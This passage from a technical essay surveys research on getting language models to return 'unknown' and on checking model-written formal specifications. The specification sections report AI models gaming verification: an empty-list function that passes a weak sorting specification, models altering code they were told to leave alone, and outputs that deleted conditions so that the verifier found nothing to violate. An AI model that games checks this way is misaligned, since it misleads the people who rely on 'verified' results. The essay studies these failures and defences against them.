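Guessing then raises the expected score even if p is 1 percent. If a wrong answer loses w points, answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds w / (1 + w), so a penalty of 3 points would require confidence above 75 percent. Many training problems come with known answers, so a model may rarely see a case where declining would have been right.

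Kirichenko and colleagues studied Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. An earlier stage seems to increase it. Ling and colleagues traced the overuse of "Unknown" mainly to instruction tuning, in which models learn from example answers, and found little overuse in the largest Gemma models. How readily a model says "unknown" therefore depends on its mix of training, which fits the differences Usman found within the Claude family.

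Usman offers another explanation, specific to schemas: developers train models to treat following a format as a strict requirement but abstaining as only a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. No experiment has yet separated this effect from models' general tendency to guess.

Several groups have tried to change the habit. The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt that it may decline. Gu and colleagues went further with Judge-Then-Solve, which trains a model to write whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it. If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop there. The order matters for the same reason that the tag should come first in a tagged union. The main part of their reward looks like this:

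| | Declines | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | +1 | – | 0 |
| Answerable question | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This reward still favors answering more than a payment system should. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a question is unanswerable, but is sure what the answer is if there is one. Declining earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and answering earns 0.4, so the model scores higher by answering. A shop could train for more caution by deducting points for invented answers.

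Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models on a single problem, which asks for the price of a phone call but leaves out the initial rate. The teacher for each model was a copy of that model whose prompt included an instruction to decline unanswerable questions. Over ten updates, each model learned to behave as if its own prompt included that instruction.

| Model | Method | Declines when it should | Correct on answerable questions |
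|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt only | 18.6% → 52.7% | 91.8% → 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 18.6% → 88.5% | 91.8% → 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 21.1% → 72.4% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt only | 47.0% → 74.8% | 90.6% → 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on one problem | 47.0% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% |

When Li and Gu trained on a version of the problem with the missing rate restored, correct refusals didn't improve, so the gain came from the missing information. One example was probably enough because the model could already recognize such gaps. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only from 53.5 to 64.1 percent. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalized reasoning that continued after the model had established whether information was missing. This improved abstention by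 14.7 percent on average and shortened the reasoning by 44 percent.

All these gains are large compared with the losses on answerable questions. But the tests used free-text answers, so they don't show whether the trained models would also return null under an enforced schema.

### Two rates to measure

Because the results vary so much by model, domain and field, a developer has to test the unknown option on the actual task. Two rates describe how well it works:

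```
use rate      =  "unknown" replies to inputs without the answer  /  all inputs without the answer
overuse rate  =  "unknown" replies to inputs with the answer     /  all inputs with the answer
```

Neither the use rate nor the overuse rate means much alone, because a model can get a perfect use rate by always answering "unknown" and a perfect overuse rate by never doing so. The two rates correspond to Ferguson and colleagues' distinction between invented and omitted values.

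The shop can build a test from old tickets that name an approver by copying each ticket and deleting the approver's name from the copy. It then runs both versions with the live system's prompt, schema and decoding engine. It should count each field separately and put replies that break the format in their own category, since a prose refusal is neither an invented value nor a usable "unknown".

The two rates become more concrete when the shop combines them with the share of tickets that lack an approver. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tickets do, and that the model performs like Qwen3-4B before and after training on one problem:

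| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Overuse rate | 0% | 3.2% |
| Invented approvers | 53 | 14 |
| Tickets sent to an employee | 47 | 115 |
| Of these, tickets that did name an approver | 0 | 29 |

Small tests can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in 40 trials with an unknown option, but Usman calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the shop would need to run about 300 test tickets without an approver and get no invented names. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the schema.

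## Does passing the check mean meeting the intent?

A program can pass a check without doing what people wanted. The condition may be so weak that wrong results satisfy it, or someone may have skipped the check. Both problems arise when models write code and specifications (formal statements of the input a program needs and the output it must produce). In recent tests, models often wrote specifications that didn't match the task, and a verifier accepted thousands that set no condition on the result. Nobody has yet shown whether people catch more mistakes by reviewing specifications or outputs.

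### An empty list that passed

In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 such specifications. One describes a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. Given 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123, the function should return 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. A model submitted a function that returns an empty list for every input, and the proof checker, Lean, accepted the proof that this function met the specification.

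With l for the input and r for the result, the specification is:

```
(for every x:   x ∈ r   ⟺   (x ∈ l and count(x, r) = 1))     and     r is sorted
```

The empty list satisfies it whatever the input:

```
x ∈ []                         false: the empty list has no members
x ∈ l and count(x, []) = 1     false: the count is 0
false ⟺ false                  true, for every x and every l
[] is sorted                   true
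```

The formula was presumably meant to require every number in the input to appear exactly once in the result. But `count` refers to the result, so leaving a number out makes both sides of the equivalence false, and the formula still holds. The function can therefore omit any numbers at all. The example input contains six different numbers, so 2⁶ = 64 different lists pass, and only one of them is right. Separating the two requirements repairs the specification:

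```
(for every x:   x ∈ r ⟺ x ∈ l)     and     (for every x in r:   count(x, r) = 1)     and     r is sorted
```

A comment in the same file contained the example input and its correct answer, so a single test run would have exposed the problem. Similarly, the "*.txt" deletion plan passed because its specification didn't protect the other files.

Bursuc and colleagues also inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language, though all of them had valid proofs.

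### Specifications copied from faulty code

One way to test a specification is to check a program with a known bug against it. If the specification matches the task, verification should fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the *Lean4Agent* group) did this with 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. Each model received the task description and the program but was not told about the bug.

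| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification failed, and the specification matched the task | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Verification failed, but the specification was wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Verification failed, specification not classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Verification passed because the specification followed the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
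| Verification passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| The specification had invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a matching specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The verifier approved between 4 and 9 percent of the faulty programs, and in more than half of those cases the model's specification described what the code did instead of what it should do. In the refund program, suppose the shop wanted to refund only the price, but the code added postage by mistake. If the model wrote `result = price + postage` as the specification, the proof would be valid even though the shop would overpay every time.

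A high pass rate can be a sign that the specifications copy the code. One correct program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to compute the number of cells in a shape. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the same formula as the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the task, it defined the number step by step, as the task did, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Across 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6 percent of the time when it was given only the code, and 25.2 percent when it was given the task as well.

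Letting models retry with the verifier's error messages raised the overall share of matching specifications from 25.0 to 29.5 percent. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repairs and worse after further rounds. An agent that keeps revising its specification until verification passes has a similar problem, because if the code is faulty, a pass means the specification is wrong.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off. They also classified specifications by running up to 40 test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgment. Some of GPT-5.5's 303 unclassified specifications may have been correct.

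*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing one specification from the request and another from the code, then checking that they are equivalent. This should expose bugs copied from the code into its specification, because the specification based on the request doesn't depend on the code. But this is hard to do well. When GPT-5.5 was given the task and the function's name and inputs, but not the rest of its code, its specifications passed for 10.4 percent of the correct programs.

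### Known right and wrong results

A specification should accept right results and reject wrong ones, and researchers can test both directly. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, take a known correct result, alter it slightly, and have a verifier determine which versions the specification allows. For a whole number, the alterations include adding or subtracting 1 or 2 and replacing the number with 0. Applied to the refund limit of 200 dollars, where the correct amount is 84, the test gives:

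```
condition:  0 < v and v <= 200

84                  right    accepted     right results accepted:   1 of 1
82, 83, 85, 86      wrong    accepted
0                   wrong    rejected     wrong results rejected:   1 of 5
```

Misu and colleagues call the first score correctness and the second completeness. A condition that allows everything scores 100 percent for correctness and 0 for completeness. Spec-Harness also scores preconditions, which can be too strict or too loose in the same way.

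The test covered 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Six language models wrote most of them, and two older tools without language models wrote the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, so they allowed any result. Only 35.6 percent scored at least 75 percent on both measures for postconditions. The scores are approximate because they rest on five test inputs per method. They matched human judgment in 67 of 100 cases.

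Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest pass rate but produced almost no useful specifications. In 90.7 percent of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. A program can't violate its specification if no input is allowed, so these proofs succeeded without showing anything about how the program behaves in real use.

Coding agents wrote better specifications when they could see their Spec-Harness scores. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol wrote verified specifications with good scores for 75 percent of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60 percent, and for 41 percent on a harder one, up from 25 percent. On the harder benchmark, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 23 to 28 percent, and the share of its specifications that passed verification fell from 68 to 45 percent because stronger conditions are harder to prove.

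*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 programming-contest problems to test whether models can write specifications from a description alone. The hidden tests include inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. To succeed, a specification must accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
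|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

A test suite with only valid examples would have missed nearly 19 percentage points of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures. Many of the failures of the last three models, which are open-weight, came from syntax errors. The stronger models often understood the problem but still wrote the wrong specification. For example, of 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly, it could solve 153 in Python.

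Having a model review the specifications didn't reliably catch the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of them.

### What a bypass leaves unchecked

A good condition doesn't help if the program skips it. The main kinds of bypass have different consequences:

| Bypass | What the checker takes for granted | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forced unwrap | the value is present | the program stops |
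| Unchecked cast | the value has the declared type | the program continues with a value of another type |
| Unproved assumption | the statement is true | the proof succeeds, but its conclusion may be false |

In a refund program, a forced unwrap at least stops the run before the payment, but an unchecked cast or a false assumption gives no warning. One false assumption can undermine an entire proof, because any statement can be proved from a false one. An endless loop can have a similar effect if the verifier doesn't check termination, since a function that never returns can't return a wrong result. For these reasons, *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, has rules against extra assumptions, infinite loops and incompatible changes to the specification.

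Bypasses also have legitimate uses. Bursuc and colleagues let models leave gaps in Lean proofs during early attempts, but a script rejected any final proof with a known bypass. The researchers found no further cheating in the successes they sampled. This suggests that the script worked, but it doesn't show how often models would leave an assumption in a proof if nobody checked.

Misu and colleagues counted changes to the code that the models were supposed to leave alone. Of the accepted specifications, 840 (5.6 percent) came with altered code. In 657 of these, the model had changed the body of the method, so the verifier had approved a different program. The rate ranged from 0.1 percent with one prompting method to 11.3 percent with another. The count doesn't show why the models made the changes, and some, such as a renamed class, may have been harmless.

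Removing the conditions altogether was more common. In 1,888 cases, the accepted output was the Java method with no specification. All 255 accepted outputs from one combination of model and prompt were of this kind. A verifier finds no violation in such a method because there are no conditions to violate. If an agent may edit the conditions and stops as soon as the verifier reports no errors, deleting a rejected condition ends the task just as fixing the code would.

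### Cloudflare's unhandled error

On 18 November 2025, a forced unwrap disrupted much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The company's report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. Those rows went into a file that Cloudflare's bot detector reads. The detector had room for 200 entries, called features, and normally used about 60, but the duplicates pushed the new file over the limit.

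The code that loads the file detected the problem. It returned a Rust `Result` containing an error, just as the type is meant to be used. In simplified form, the calling code was:

```
features = load_features(file).unwrap()     // stop the program if there is an error
```

The program stopped on machines across the network, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

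Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people as well. The older version had in effect replaced a missing value with a default, and the newer one had stopped. Neither was a good response, and a type checker would accept both. It would also accept a better one:

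```
match load_features(file) {
  Ok(new_features) => replace_current(new_features)
  Err(problem)     => { keep_current();  alert_engineer(problem) }
}
```

Cloudflare ended the outage in much the same way, by restoring an earlier version of the file. The `Result` type made the decision to stop visible, since a reviewer can search the code for `unwrap` and check whether stopping is acceptable at each place. Stopping is often right just before a payment, but it was wrong for software that millions of people needed to keep running.

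### Closing the bypasses

Some languages have a restricted mode that forbids bypasses. The bibliography agent ELBA uses Safe Haskell, and the TACIT system relies on Scala's safe mode, both of which reject unchecked casts. Both languages still let a library use unsafe features internally if someone vouches for it, which makes that library part of the trusted base.

Safe Haskell also allows functions that crash when a value is missing. A Rust team can go further and have a tool reject every `unwrap`. But programmers may then supply a default value instead, which can also go wrong, as it did in the older Cloudflare software.

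For proofs, a team can approve a list of axioms, which are statements a proof may use without proving them. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, and it records a missing proof as an axiom too, so a script can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside the approved list. That list is usually Lean's three standard axioms. Some projects need their own, such as the rules in EG-VAR that connect table columns to claims about the world, and people have to review each addition. Checking axioms doesn't catch weak specifications, though. The empty-list proof would pass because it proves exactly what the specification requires.

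A program can catch changes to the specification itself by comparing the versions from before and after an agent's edit. The comparison has to include every definition the specification uses. For example, the meaning of "r is sorted" depends on the definition of `sorted`. Comparing the text is easy but can reject harmless changes, so Misu and colleagues allow some edits, such as new helper methods. Comparing the meaning requires proving that both versions are equivalent, which a solver can't always do.

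It is safer to keep the specification where the model can't edit it. Bursuc and colleagues give the model a file with blanks, and their own program copies the model's answers into the original file. A company can do something similar by giving its agent read-only access to the specification and running the verifier on a separate machine.

If the specification is wrong, however, the agent needs an acceptable way to report that. In the vericoding tests, the prompt asked for a list of code blocks and no explanations. A model that noticed the error in the sorting specification could have mentioned it only in a code comment, where no program would look for it. A sum type could give it a better option:

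```
Attempt = Proved(code: Text, proof: Text)
        | NotProved(reason: Text)
        | SpecificationSuspect(reason: Text)
```

The surrounding program could then send the last case to a person. As with other "unknown" options, developers would have to measure how often models choose it when they should.

### Reviewing specifications or reviewing outputs

Tolmach and Klaus argue that making proofs easier only shifts the difficulty to the specification. A faulty specification affects every run, yet its results are still labeled "verified". Even a correct specification may cover only part of the intent. Yan and colleagues point out that proven code can still behave unexpectedly on inputs outside the specification, and a check on recorded evidence can pass after the facts have changed.

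Wang and colleagues also found that informal reasoning can judge programs better than current formal methods. In the HoarePrompt method, a model describes in words what is true at each point in a program, then decides whether the program meets the task's requirements. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5 percent of correct programs and 6.4 percent of faulty ones. With GPT-5.5's best formal specifications, the verifier accepted only about a third of the correct programs.

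Defenders can reply that these tests mostly measure specifications that no person had reviewed. They propose that people review a short specification once instead of every output. People seem able to judge specifications consistently. In a study by Misu and colleagues, two doctoral students independently rated how complete 100 specifications were and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

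The tests also measure how completely a description covers a program's behavior, and simple safety limits aren't meant to be complete. A low completeness score is acceptable for the 200-dollar limit, as long as nobody treats the limit as proof that the amount is right.

Writing specifications may also be worth the time if each one covers many outputs. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program. An employee who takes a minute to check a refund could check 264 refunds in 4.4 hours. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would therefore save time if its refund policy doesn't change often.

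A short specification can still be hard to check. The sorting specification fits on one line and had appeared in the CLEVER benchmark before Bursuc and colleagues used it. A reader who knows what the formula is supposed to mean can easily overlook what it allows.

A direct comparison could settle much of this dispute. Experienced employees would decide the right outcome for several thousand support tickets. One group of reviewers would spend a fixed number of hours correcting the specification for a refund agent, and another would spend the same amount of time checking its individual refunds. Researchers would count the wrong payments that went out and the correct ones that were blocked. They would then repeat the test after a change in policy. If the first group let fewer wrong payments through without blocking many more correct ones, the defenders would be right about this kind of task.

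A third group could review the specification along with examples of wrong results it accepts, like those Spec-Harness generates. It is probably easier to notice that an $83 refund passes when the price was $84 than to notice that a formula lacks a condition.
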